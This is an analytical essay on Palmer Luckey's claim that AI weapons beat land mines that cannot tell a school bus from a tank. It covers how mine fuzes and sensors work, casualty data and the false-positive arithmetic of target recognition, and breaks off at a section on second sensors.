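# Palmer Luckey's land mine argument for AI weapons

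## What did Luckey say, and when?

Palmer Luckey is an American entrepreneur who founded the weapons company Anduril Industries in 2017. He argues that putting artificial intelligence into weapons is morally better than leaving it out, and his favorite illustration is a land mine. He says that a mine with no intelligence cannot tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor (tanks and other armored vehicles), and that nobody earns "moral high ground" by making one. He has used the line on American television, at a TED conference and in front of a university audience. His wording and exactly what he was defending changed from one occasion to the next, so it helps to establish the versions and their dates before testing the argument.

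### Luckey, Anduril and autonomous weapons

Luckey made his money in virtual reality. At 19 he started Oculus, a headset maker, and in 2014 he sold it to Facebook for $2 billion. Facebook later fired him. According to CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, Luckey blames the firing on his $9,000 donation to a group that backed Donald Trump, while Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, denies that Luckey's politics were the reason. Luckey is the founder and chief technology officer of Anduril. Journalists often call him its chief executive, but that is Brian Schimpf, another co-founder. Current Affairs had to correct this point in *Palmer Luckey Is Our Most Terrifyingly Deranged Billionaire*, a hostile essay from 2026.

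Anduril develops weapons with its own money and then sells them to governments as finished products, whereas older defense contractors mostly use public money for development. Anduril's products include a submarine called the Dive XL, a fighter jet called Fury that has no cockpit, and Roadrunner, a jet-powered interceptor that takes off, finds an enemy drone and strikes it, or lands again if it finds none. Luckey told the Hoover Institution (2026) in May that the company had about 7,000 employees, and his interviewer put its value at around $60 billion. In March 2026, its many federal contracts were combined into one, worth up to $20 billion according to Current Affairs. None of the weapons that Anduril showed CBS is a land mine; Luckey chose the mine as an illustration.

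Most of these products share one piece of software, Lattice. It gathers data from satellites, drones, radar and cameras, works out what is where, and can move machines and carry out missions faster than a person could. Luckey called it the "AI brain" of the company's missiles, submarines and jets in *Palmer Luckey on the Next Generation of Intelligence* (2026), an episode of the International Spy Museum's podcast, SpyCast. The submarine needs no contact with anybody once it has its instructions. Luckey told CBS News that an operator could send it off for months to listen for particular signatures, with orders to run from one, hide from another and follow a third.

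An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People still design it, decide where to send it and switch it on, but nobody picks the particular target or approves the particular shot. With a remote-controlled drone, an operator does both. A weapon can meet this definition without containing any AI, and Luckey emphasizes this point, as his TED answer below shows.

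His opinions on AI weapons now have some official influence. Around the end of September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of automated and AI-powered weapons. Luckey leads the 120-day study with Elon Musk and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Palmer Luckey at DealBook*. McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, reported for NPR that the appointments drew ethical criticism because Anduril and Musk's company SpaceX could both profit from the study's recommendations.

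### The exchange on 60 Minutes

The version most people quote comes from a profile of Luckey that the CBS News program *60 Minutes* broadcast on 18 May 2025. The correspondent Sharyn Alfonsi had interviewed him in April. CBS News' *Anduril CEO unveils the Fury unmanned fighter jet* contains the exchange. Alfonsi pointed out that the idea of autonomous weapons scares some people. Luckey agreed that it was a scary idea, but said that was the world we live in and that he found it "a lot scarier" to imagine a weapon with no intelligence at all.

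Luckey then said, "There's no moral high ground to making a land mine that can't tell the ..." between "a school bus full of children and Russian armor." He added that having no weapons was not an option, and that the question was "between smart weapons and dumb weapons."

People who repeat the remark usually leave out that last sentence. Without it, Luckey could seem to object to land mines themselves, which would put him close to the humanitarian groups that want to ban them. The sentence makes the mine stand for any weapon that lacks AI, and turns the remark into a claim about which choices are open to an army. Someone could agree with what he says about the mine and still reject that claim.

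Alfonsi also asked whether AI weapons might go rogue. Luckey said that was something to be aware of, but that he worried a lot more about "evil people with mediocre advances in technology." According to CBS News, he also said that every Anduril weapon has a "kill switch" that lets a person step in.

### Earlier versions: Sydney, Pepperdine and TED

Luckey seems to have used the phrase "moral high ground" before he used the land mine example. In August 2022 he gave a free public talk in Sydney, part of a campaign to recruit engineers for Anduril's new Australian branch. Julia Scott-Stevenson, a research fellow at the University of Technology Sydney, wrote about it soon afterwards in *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war* (2022), which places the talk on a Thursday. Anduril's *From Oculus Rift to military tech, Palmer Luckey is in Australia* (2022) invited journalists to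 meet him in the city on Thursday 18 August, so the talk almost certainly took place that day.

The first audience question was about the risks of autonomous AI. Luckey began his reply much as he would answer Alfonsi almost three years later, saying that autonomy might do "really spooky things" but that evil people with very basic AI concerned him more. According to Scott-Stevenson, he then suggested that refusing to work on autonomous weapons gave nobody the moral high ground, because "less principled people" would do the work instead. She paraphrases him here without quotation marks, so the phrase could be her own. Her account doesn't mention a land mine, but it is a short write-up of a long evening and may have left it out. Ampel's *In the Ops Room with Palmer Luckey* (2022), a 47-minute live interview with the same title as the talk, came out as a podcast on 31 August.

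At this stage, Luckey was arguing about who should build such weapons, and making a case for taking a job at Anduril. His argument did not involve how well a weapon can recognize its target.

Luckey was making the land mine argument by 1 October 2024, when Pepperdine University in California livestreamed a conversation between him and its president, Jim Gash. Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’* reports that Luckey brought up critics who hold that a robot should never decide who lives and who dies, and answered them by asking "where's the moral high ground in a landmine that can't tell the difference" between a bus full of schoolkids and "a Russian tank"? Just before that, he had asked what moral victory there was in having to drop bigger bombs, with more collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property), because the rules forbid a precise weapon that can get past Russian or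 Chinese jamming. In both examples, Luckey's complaint is that a rule its supporters regard as humane leaves an army with a cruder weapon that kills more bystanders.

In the same conversation, Luckey, who once studied journalism, told Gash that he no longer thinks like a journalist. "I'm a propagandist," he said, adding that he would twist the truth if it got people to believe what he needed them to believe. His critics often quote this. It is a fair reason to check his factual claims carefully, but whether his argument about mines is sound doesn't depend on who makes it.

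Luckey spoke at the TED conference on 8 April 2025. He opened with an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which the United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days, and mainly argued that enough cheap, smart weapons would deter an enemy from starting a war. Land mines came up afterwards, in a short question session with the technologist Bilawal Sidhu, who mentioned that some people don't want anyone to build killer robots. Luckey replied, "I love killer robots," according to the text in Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*.

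Luckey argued that for thousands of years people have built tools that separate the making of a weapon from the moment of violence, such as pit traps, spike traps and anti-ship mines. He also listed modern systems that already fire by themselves, such as the close-in guns that protect warships from incoming missiles and drones. He called refusing a technology that could give better results "an abdication of responsibility." He said "There's no moral high ground in saying, 'I refuse to use AI,'" when the reason is not wanting mines to be able to distinguish a school bus from Russian armor.

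Luckey was describing what he thinks a refusal amounts to in practice, not a reason that opponents of autonomous weapons give. At TED he also shifted the blame to the person who turns AI down, having criticized the mine itself at Pepperdine. The TED answer includes a test for particular cases, which the television version lacks. Luckey told Sidhu that the right way to look at it is "problem by problem," asking of each weapon whether it is ethical and whether people are taking responsibility for the use of force. He also had replies for those who would prefer remote control.

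Luckey may have used the TED wording and the *60 Minutes* wording within days of each other, and it is hard to tell which came first. CBS broadcast its interview almost six weeks after the TED session, but Alfonsi recorded it in April, the month of the conference.

### Fox News, and the search for a 2026 version

Luckey returned to the theme in an interview with Shannon Bream on *Fox News Sunday*, according to Thubron's *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*. A blog's repost of a news story, *Palmer Luckey makes ethical argument for using AI in War* (2025), is dated Monday 8 December 2025, which puts the broadcast on Sunday 7 December. Luckey told Bream that decisions about life and death are too morally fraught not to use the best technology available, "whether it's AI or quantum, or anything else." He said that anyone killing people has to be as certain as possible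 and minimize collateral damage. He therefore saw "no moral high ground in using inferior technology," even if it lets a country boast, "We never let a robot decide who lives and who dies."

This is the most general form of the argument, and the line about inferior technology doesn't depend on the land mine example. On *60 Minutes*, Luckey did use the example but didn't specify the type of mine. The type matters because anti-vehicle mines (often called anti-tank mines) are designed for vehicles to set off, while anti-personnel mines, the other main type, go off when a person steps on them or comes near them, and fall under a different treaty regime. A school bus and a tank are both vehicles, so his comparison fits anti-vehicle mines.

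He continued to argue along these lines in 2026, but the land mine example is harder to find. The SpyCast interview of 7 April mentions a minefield only as a metaphor for the rules that AI companies might impose on the Pentagon. The example is also missing from his conversation with Peter Robinson for the Hoover Institution, recorded on 7 May at the Reagan Library in California, but Luckey made a similar argument there. Robinson read him a warning by Henry Kissinger that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighter planes meet. Luckey answered that the AI in a weapon is very different from a chatbot, and gave the example of telling a fishing boat from a Chinese destroyer. He said a destroyer's heat, outline, electronic emissions and wake are so distinctive that he would "bet my life on every single detection."

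That is a stronger claim than any he has made about the mine, where he says only that it is wrong to build a weapon that cannot tell the difference. When he spoke about the destroyer, he claimed that AI can do so every time, at least at sea. In the same answer, he advised the audience to take what he says "with a pound of salt" because he makes so much money selling arms, and to ask the officers who have to use the weapons.

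In November he was on stage again, at the *New York Times*'s DealBook Summit. Stanciuc's account of the event covers Ukraine's access to an American military satellite network, weather control and new nuclear tests. Luckey is not known to have repeated the land mine line in 2026.

### How the remark acquired an August 2026 date

The date of 5 August 2026 comes from the technology site TechRadar, which ran the line that day as its "quote of the day," a series of sayings by technology figures past and present. Afifi-Sabet wrote in *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky* (the misspelling is in the headline) that Luckey had said it in the question session after a TED talk. He didn't date the talk, so readers in August could easily assume that the remark was new.

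TechRadar also gets the setting wrong. The words it printed, beginning with the admission that it is a scary idea, are those of the *60 Minutes* interview, down to the "I mean" in the middle. Luckey did talk about mines and school buses at TED, which presumably explains the mix-up, but there he used the other wording, about a person who refuses AI. TechRadar also ended the quotation at "Russian armor", omitting the sentence about smart and dumb weapons, although the article has a subheading on that contrast. The site had already featured a Luckey quotation once that summer, on 22 June, when *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) used the Fox line about inferior technology, by then half a year old.

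Current Affairs writes that CBS questioned Luckey "last August," meaning August 2025, but it is clearly quoting the *60 Minutes* interview. CBS may have repeated the segment that month. Its page on the Fury jet says the video was "originally" published on 18 May 2025, which is consistent with a later repeat but does not prove one. A repeat would not be a new remark, and it would still have aired a year before TechRadar's article.

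### Whom he was answering

Luckey's most prominent opponent is António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who considers lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" and wants international law to ban them. CBS dates the statement it quotes to May 2025, after Alfonsi's interview, so Luckey was responding on the program to Guterres's long-held position rather than to that statement. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch take a similar view and call the weapons "killer robots." Luckey told Alfonsi that he usually doesn't argue with people who hold this view. When he does, he asks them whether NATO should arm itself with squirt guns or slingshots, or perhaps send Vladimir Putin sternly worded letters. At Pepperdine, Gizmodo reported, he accused America's adversaries of running a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries into giving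 up AI weapons.

Luckey most often responds to the slogan that a robot should never pull the trigger, or never decide who lives and who dies. He cited it in nearly the same form at Pepperdine, at TED and on Fox. He told the TED audience that such things "sound pretty good" but that the people who say them have not usually examined the problem.

In Sydney he had sounded closer to them. He said Anduril would always keep a "human in the loop" and that its software was making no life-or-death decisions "without a person who's directly responsible for that happening." Scott-Stevenson already thought this was hard to reconcile with Luckey's prediction, earlier that evening, of billions of robots that nobody could pilot individually. The two statements are compatible if "responsible" means that a person answers for the weapon's actions without choosing each target, and his question at TED, whether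 people are taking responsibility, can be read that way. But that is a much weaker promise than most listeners would understand from "human in the loop."

### The argument in three steps

Put together from its versions, and in plain words, the argument runs as follows.

1. Armies will go on using weapons, including weapons that act with nobody at the trigger, as traps and mines always have. The real choice is therefore between smart weapons and dumb ones.
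2. A dumb weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers. A smart one can, or at least can do it better, and so it will kill fewer people by mistake.
3. Anyone who has to use force ought to use the means that kills the fewest people by mistake. To refuse AI in weapons on principle is therefore no moral achievement, and the right course is to judge each weapon separately and to have people take responsibility for its use.

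## What can land mines tell apart today?

Luckey assumes in his example that a land mine reacts the same way to a school bus as to a tank. Whether it does depends on the fuze, the part of a mine that senses a target and sets off the explosive. Some fuzes respond only to weight, while others detect metal, heat, sound or vibration. Armies were already using mines with such sensors in the last century.

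### How a fuze works

The simplest fuze is a pressure plate. Enough weight on the plate releases a spring-loaded pin, which strikes the detonator. Anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines both use this mechanism, but anti-vehicle mines need more force and carry much more explosive. The PMN-2, a Russian anti-personnel mine, needs about 15 kg to set it off and holds 100 grams of explosive, according to the *Explosive Ordnance Guide for Ukraine*, a handbook from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining. The TM-62M, an anti-vehicle mine of Soviet design, needs more than 150 kg and holds 7.5 kg of explosive.

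Some anti-vehicle mines give pedestrians less margin than that. In March 2001 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) invited experts to Geneva to go through the fuzes one by one. Its *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001) mentions mines that go off under as little as 10 kg, and some of the experts recommended that mines require at least 150 kg. Even that may be too low. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) describes research with Loughborough University in which people who ran, skipped or got down from a truck could exert far more than the equivalent of 150 kg.

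A pressure plate works only if a wheel or track rolls over it. To catch a vehicle that straddles the mine, some designs add a tilt rod, a mast about 60 cm high that any part of the vehicle's underside can push over. The mast acts as a lever, so on the American M21 a push of less than 2 kg is enough, and a person walking into the rod can easily push that hard. The experts in Geneva found it hard to imagine a tilt rod that would still stop vehicles but that no person could set off. Human Rights Watch reported that Canada, France and the United Kingdom had destroyed stocks of tilt rods by 2002.

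Magnetic fuzes need no contact. They measure the metal close to the mine, or the change in the magnetic field as a vehicle drives over it. Manufacturers have a reason to set the threshold high, because a mine that fires while a tank is beside it does the tank little harm. A person carrying a bunch of keys should therefore not set one off, but the ICRC experts thought that such a fuze would "almost certainly" fire under an ordinary car or a tractor.

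Seismic sensors pick up vibration in the ground, and acoustic sensors pick up sound. The experts knew of no anti-vehicle mine that relied on either alone, and said a seismic sensor cannot locate its target precisely enough. Designers mostly use these sensors to switch on a second sensor that uses more power, often an infrared one. A passive infrared sensor reacts to an object's heat, and engineers can set it to ignore body heat. An active infrared sensor sends out a beam and, when used alone, works much like a tripwire.

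Each of these mines has a target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target. For a TM-62M with a pressure plate, the profile is anything that presses down hard enough. Adding sensors narrows the profile because the mine fires only when several readings match. Russia's PTKM-1R, first shown at arms fairs in 2021, has four acoustic and two seismic sensors, and its makers claim it can classify vehicles and give priority to armored ones. The GICHD reports this as a claim and adds that little is known about the mine.

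### A car, a bus and a tank on the same mine

The TM-62 is a fair test of Luckey's description because it is common. It was the Soviet military's main anti-tank mine, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Armed Forces Receive New Domestic Anti-Tank Landmines*, and Ukraine now makes what appears to be an updated version, the TM-2025. The metal-cased TM-62M has been in wide use in Ukraine since 2014, including at roadblocks.

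In 2002, Human Rights Watch listed the TM-62M's trigger weight as 150 to 550 kg, while a French data sheet, Bibliomines' *TM 62 M*, gives 175 to 600 kg for the mine's usual pressure fuze. These ranges are only a rough guide, because the experts in Geneva warned that the force needed to set off a mine in the field can be very different from the manufacturer's figure.

Only one wheel presses on the mine at a time, so the load on each wheel matters more than the weight of the whole vehicle. The table uses rounded, typical weights and divides them evenly among the wheels. A tracked vehicle rests on a row of road wheels inside each track.

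| Vehicle | Weight (metric tons) | Wheels | Average load per wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family car | 1.5 | 4 | about 375 kg |
| Full-size American school bus with children aboard | 13 | 6 | about 2,200 kg |
| BMP-2, a Russian tracked infantry carrier | 14 | 12 | about 1,200 kg |
| T-72, a Russian tank | 44 | 12 | about 3,700 kg |

A car falls in the middle of the published range, so it may or may not set off the mine. The bus is more than three times the highest figure. Luckey is right about this mine, because it would go off under the bus as surely as under the tank.

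Stiffening the plate would not solve the problem, because a plate too stiff for the bus to set off would also be too stiff for the BMP-2, which is Russian armor too. Tracks also spread a vehicle's weight over a large area, so a tank presses less hard on any one spot than its size suggests. The ICRC report mentions one mine that makes use of this by requiring pressure across a wide part of the plate, but it was designed to tell a vehicle from a person.

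Armies also have a reason to keep the threshold low. One suggestion in Geneva was to set it at 175 to 225 kg, based on the lightest military vehicle, a motorcycle carrying a dispatch rider. Nearly any civilian vehicle would also set off a mine that sensitive. Human Rights Watch recorded that a TM-62 mine killed a tractor driver in a field near Kyivka, in Ukraine's Chernihiv region, in May 2022.

### The PARM, a mine that a car can cross

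Germany has had a more selective mine since the 1980s, and it contains no AI. The Panzerabwehrrichtmine, or PARM, stands on a tripod at the side of a road and fires an armor-piercing warhead into the flank of a passing vehicle. Frank Sauer, a researcher at Bundeswehr University Munich, explains the trigger. According to Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, it works like this:

1. Soldiers stretch a thin fiber-optic cable across the road, and the mine measures how much light comes through it.
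2. A vehicle that drives over the cable squeezes it, which changes the amount of light. A car squeezes it too little to matter.
3. A tank squeezes it enough to fire the mine. Tracks also tend to destroy the cable, and that fires the mine too.

The PARM distinguishes some civilian vehicles from tanks by the pressure they put on a cable, but this method is imperfect. Sauer sees a real risk that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tire could set it off, because the pebble would concentrate the load on a small spot. He doesn't discuss buses. A loaded school bus is much closer in weight to that truck than to a car, and no public test seems to show whether one would set off the mine.

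The ICRC report, however, concluded that a person can easily set off a breakwire fuze, whether it uses fine wire or fiber-optic cable, and that no anti-vehicle mine should depend on one alone. Human Rights Watch listed the PARM among the breakwire mines. The ICRC report and Sauer could both be right if the PARM's sensor is less sensitive than others of its type. That is possible, since the experts were judging the whole type and Sauer was judging only this mine. But neither account gives measurements, so the claim about cars is best treated as a description of how the mine is meant to behave.

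Valpolini (2024), in *Eurosatory 2024*, reported that the manufacturer, TDW, had resumed production of the original PARM after a ten-year gap and was making thousands for Ukraine and for the German army, which had given its own away.

### The infrared successors

Germany's next version is the PARM 2, which the army calls the DM22. Fiorenza reports in *Germany procures DM22s to replace anti-tank mines sent to Ukraine* that parliament's budget committee approved a first 2,600 for €68 million, with deliveries to begin in 2026 and an option for 10,000 more. The DM22 can use an active and passive infrared sensor, which extends its range from 40 meters to 100.

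TDW has described a radio-controlled mine called the PARM NextGen, with first deliveries due in late 2026. A soldier with a handset can make up to three of the mines safe, arm them again or fire them from several hundred meters away. Each mine has vibration and acoustic sensors that activate its infrared sensor. The NextGen may or may not be the same weapon as the DM22, because both have an infrared sensor and a 30-day life but their published ranges and warhead sizes differ.

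TDW's managing director, Andreas Seitz, told Valpolini that the new sensor gives "a better capability to discriminate targets," but the only improvement he explained was in timing. The old cable could not show how far away the tank was, while the new sensor can determine the best moment to fire. Cociani (2021), in *DSEI 2021*, reported that an earlier prototype would let soldiers program the mine to allow a set number of vehicles past before it fired. This feature would count vehicles without distinguishing tanks from buses. TDW is not known to have published a trial in which the sensor kept the mine from firing at a civilian vehicle.

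The handset probably protects a school bus better than the sensor does. A soldier who can see the road can keep the mines disarmed while the bus goes by and arm them when the tanks arrive, so the mines don't have to tell the two apart. But the soldier has to stay within a few hundred meters of an enemy advance, with a working radio and a clear view.

### The XM204

The US Army's XM204 comes closest to the mine Luckey seems to want. Soldiers place it by hand and arm it, and it then detects and tracks vehicles by itself. According to Army Technology, when a vehicle comes within range, the mine launches a smaller munition into the air, which identifies the vehicle and fires a projectile at it.

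The Army meant the mine to engage "heavy and light tracked vehicles," according to *Terrain Shaping Obstacles (TSO)*, an assessment covering 2022 by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. A mine that fired only at tracked vehicles would not fire at a school bus, which has wheels. It might also not fire at some enemy vehicles, such as Russia's wheeled BTR troop carriers.

The Army was in a hurry to field the XM204 by 2023, but DOT&E judged the tests inadequate to show how it would perform across different terrain, weather and battlefield conditions. The tests included too few full shots at realistic moving targets to estimate how often it hits. Soldiers had put it in places where it could not track vehicles, because their training had not properly explained how terrain affects the sensors. The XM204 also did not appear on track to meet its reliability requirement.

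Those doubts are mostly about whether the XM204 can hit tanks. A mine could hit tanks reliably and still attack buses. The live warhead tests used tracked vehicles, and DOT&E's public assessment describes no trial in which a civilian truck or bus drove past.

The XM204 has since completed first article testing, which checks whether units from the production line meet the contract's specification. Textron Systems' *Textron XM204 Completes First Article Testing* (2025), a press release from the manufacturer, announced that the munition was ready for production. Soldier Systems' *Army’s XM204 Terrain-Shaping Munition Set for Fielding in Europe* carried the Army's statement that the tests had validated its performance, reliability and safety features. The tests should settle some of the doubts about reliability, but they provide little evidence about whether the XM204 can tell a bus from a military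 vehicle unless the specification covers that.

The Army may also lay the XM204 alongside older mines. Army Technology reported a test in Arizona that combined it with Volcano mines, which attack vehicles from below. Human Rights Watch lists the Volcano anti-vehicle mine as having a magnetic fuze. If that fuze works as the Geneva experts expected magnetic fuzes generally to work, a Volcano mine could destroy a bus a few meters after the XM204 correctly ignored it.

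### Whom mines hurt

Many real victims encounter mines in circumstances unlike Luckey's example, in which a bus meets a mine in the middle of a war, with Russian armor on the same road. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual *Landmine Monitor* recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and unexploded munitions, about 84% of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). That was about 10% more than the 6,279 reported for 2024 in UN News' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025). It was also the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

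Of those 6,929 people, 1,955 died. Children were half of the civilian casualties whose age was known, according to *Antallet af ofre for landminer er det højeste i fem år* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T. Some accounts omit the qualification about age, which makes the share sound more certain than it is. The share is still well above the 36% that the campaign has recorded since 1999.

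The *Landmine Monitor* explains that so many victims are children partly because children are more likely than adults to handle explosives deliberately, often mistaking them for toys. A mine that could recognize a school bus would not protect a child who picks up an unexploded shell in a field.

The country figures also show that the danger continues after a war ends. Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war lay mines, had the most casualties, at 1,891. Syria had 1,602, up more than 50%, after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024 and people began to go home. Report co-author Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan told the Associated Press that Syria's was "a post-war crisis."

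These totals don't show how many people were in vehicles. The best available comparison is an old one from GICHD's *Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2012), which found that an anti-vehicle mine claims on average more than twice as many victims per incident as an anti-personnel mine, and sometimes more than ten, as one would expect when a mine destroys a full vehicle. There seems to be no public count of buses struck by mines, so nobody can say how often Luckey's example happens.

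### Mines that stop working

Engineers have a partial answer to the post-war deaths, and it has nothing to do with recognizing targets. They can limit how long a mine stays dangerous:

- A self-destructing mine blows itself up after a set time.
- A self-neutralizing mine disables its own fuze after a set time, but the explosive stays where it is.
- A self-deactivating mine stops working when a part it cannot do without runs out, usually the battery.
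- A remotely deactivated mine goes safe when somebody sends it a signal, and usually goes live again on another.

The TM-62M with its ordinary pressure fuze has none of these. Ball bearings hold back its striker, which needs no battery, so a farmer can set the mine off years after the war. The original PARM switches itself off after 40 days and the NextGen after 30. Russia's PTKM-1R self-destructs within ten days.

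A timer and a target sensor protect different people. A TM-62M with a 30-day timer would still destroy a school bus on the second day, but should not destroy one that came along ten years later. A mine that recognized tanks perfectly but never expired would let the bus pass on the second day, but somebody would still have to dig it up, and until then people might reasonably refuse to use the road. GICHD's *Humanitarian Impact from MOTAPM* (mines other than anti-personnel mines) found that this loss of access makes poor communities more vulnerable and raises the cost of getting aid to them.

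Timers can fail. The GICHD guide describes the self-destruct mechanism on one Russian anti-personnel mine, the PFM-1S, as "not very reliable" and warns that it may leave the mine in a sensitive state. Even a low failure rate matters when an army scatters thousands of mines, because deminers have to treat every mine as live.

Better sensors can also make mine clearance more dangerous. The same guide warns that two magnetically triggered mines, the German DM-31 and the French HPD-2, may go off when a deminer approaches with a detector. A plain pressure plate doesn't react to a detector held above it. The French mine can be active for up to 90 days, and the danger from its sensor should fall after that. A mine with better sensors is therefore an improvement for clearance teams only if it also switches itself off reliably.

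### Smart minefields on NATO's eastern border

NATO countries near Russia are now buying mines that combine sensors with remote control. Sauer traces the renewed interest to 2023, when Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive. He says the new defenses in the Baltic states, Finland and Poland rely heavily on mapped, networked anti-vehicle mines that soldiers can switch off from a distance. Soldiers could let their own forces through such a minefield and clear it more easily afterward.

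Lithuania received its first Sentry anti-tank mines, made by the Finnish company Forcit Defence, in late 2024. A Polish company, MBF Group, is trying to form a consortium with Estonian partners and Ukrainian support to build whole smart minefields, according to *NATO Is Building ‘Smart Minefields’ Along the Russian Border* (2026), a Peter Suciu article reposted on QOSHE. The planned mines would have seismic and acoustic sensors and an encrypted radio network. A prototype has worked in realistic conditions, but the minefields are still some way from entering service.

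The Lithuanian defense ministry says that the Sentry "recognizes and identifies hostile targets," and Suciu writes that it can determine whether an armored vehicle is friendly. Neither is quite the ability in Luckey's example, because an army could build a mine that recognizes the army's own tanks, by their sound or by a radio signal, but can't recognize civilian traffic. Suciu also says that smart mines stay inert near "neutral" targets, but he offers no test results, and the components he lists would not by themselves show that a mine can identify a bus.

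The same governments are also bringing back simpler weapons. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all left the Ottawa Convention, the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The treaty doesn't ban anti-vehicle mines such as the Sentry, so they didn't need to leave it to buy those. Poland intends to lay anti-personnel mines along its borders with Russia and Belarus as part of a defensive line called Eastern Shield. Its deputy defense minister, Paweł Bejda, said the country had no other choice.

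## How would a weapon tell a school bus from a tank, and how often would it be wrong?

Nobody outside the industry can say how often a real mine would mistake a school bus for a tank, as in Luckey's example, because there are no public tests of mines against civilian buses. But researchers have published a great deal about automatic target recognition, software that uses sensor data to classify objects as tanks, trucks, buses and so on. Their work explains how a mine could tell a bus from a tank and gives a rough idea of how well similar software does it.

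### From a sensor reading to a shot

A mine with this software would go through five steps whenever something came near:

1. Sensors turn the scene into numbers. A camera records light, a thermal camera records heat and a microphone records sound.
2. Detection software picks out the part of the data that contains an object, and separates it from the road, the trees and the shadows.
3. A classifier gives the object a score for each class it knows. The classifier is usually a neural network, a program that engineers train on many labeled examples. A bus might score 0.90 as a bus, 0.08 as a truck and 0.02 as a tank.
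4. The software compares the score for "tank" with a confidence threshold, a minimum that people set in advance. An object that scores below it doesn't count as a target.
5. If the score is high enough, the mine checks any remaining conditions, such as whether it is armed, whether the object is in range and whether its other sensors agree. If so, it fires.

A false positive, in which the weapon classifies a civilian object as a military target, is the error that kills people on a bus. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of research on recognizing targets by radar, gives the usual formula for the false-positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), where FP is the number of non-targets that the software wrongly calls targets and TN is the number it correctly identifies as non-targets. The detection rate is the share of real targets that it recognizes. Many papers report only accuracy,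 the share of all answers that were right, which counts a bus mistaken for a tank and a tank mistaken for a bus as equally bad.

Raising the threshold spares more buses but lets more tanks through. There is no technically correct setting, so someone in the army that lays the mine has to decide how many tanks it is willing to miss to spare one bus.

### A mine that checks weight, shape, heat and sound

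In the essay that describes the German PARM, Sauer imagines an AI version of that mine that targets the T-72 tank. A thermal camera and a trained classifier check the object's outline for size, tracks and a turret, and check the heat of its engine and exhaust. A microphone checks the sound, and the PARM's existing cable checks the weight. The mine fires only if all of these match a T-72, and soldiers can switch it off by radio. Sauer wrote in 2024 that no such mine existed yet, though some entering the market worked in a similar way.

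Luckey then asks what false-positive rate an army should require before certifying the mine, such as 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. He leaves the question open because he considers it political as well as technical and expects armies to answer it differently. He also asks whether the mine should disable itself when it loses its radio link, and whether it should keep the old cable so that an enemy cannot make it fire at a minivan by tricking its camera. The cable would protect a minivan better than a loaded school bus, which is much heavier.

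### 10,000 civilian vehicles and 20 tanks

A rate of one in a million is more or less strict depending on what drives past. Suppose 10,000 heavy civilian vehicles and 20 tanks pass a mine during its life, in random order. These numbers are invented, but 10,000 vehicles over 30 days is about 330 trucks and buses a day, which is plausible for a main road.

A pressure mine goes off under the first of them. The probability that this vehicle is civilian is 10,000/10,020, or 99.8%.

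If the mine had a classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and could fire any number of times, it would be expected to fire at 19 of the 20 tanks and 10 of the 10,000 civilian vehicles. A real mine fires only once, and the chance that its shot hits a civilian vehicle is 10 in 29, or about 34%.

Luckey could fairly point out that this is a great improvement on 99.8%. But it is still a high risk for a classifier that is right about 999 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles. The risk is high because the base rate, the share of passing vehicles that are military, is only 0.2% here, so about 500 civilian vehicles pass the mine for every military one.

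The table keeps the traffic and the detection rate the same and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Expected civilian triggers in 10,000 passes | Chance that the one shot hits a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.005% |

If an army laid 10,000 mines on roads like this one, each certified to the looser of Sauer's two figures, it should expect about five to destroy a civilian vehicle. If the mines were certified to the stricter figure, probably none would.

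The risk also changes with the traffic, even if the software doesn't. During an assault, when most civilians have fled, perhaps 20 civilian vehicles and 20 tanks pass. A mine with the 0.1% classifier then has only about a 0.1% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle before a tank. On a road that the tanks never reach, the same mine would almost certainly hit a civilian vehicle at some point during 10,000 passes. This is a strong reason to keep such mines switched off until the enemy is close.

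Testers also have to show that a mine meets its standard. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) works through this problem for self-driving cars. If the true error rate is p, the probability of getting through N trials without an error is (1 − p) to the power of N, which falls below 5% once N reaches about 3/p. To be 95% confident of a rate below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million civilian passes with no mistakes. At one pass every ten seconds, day and night, that would take almost a year, and the stricter figure would take almost ten. Testing on recorded or simulated traffic would be quicker, but the results would apply to real roads only to the extent that the test traffic resembled real traffic.

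### Does a second sensor help?

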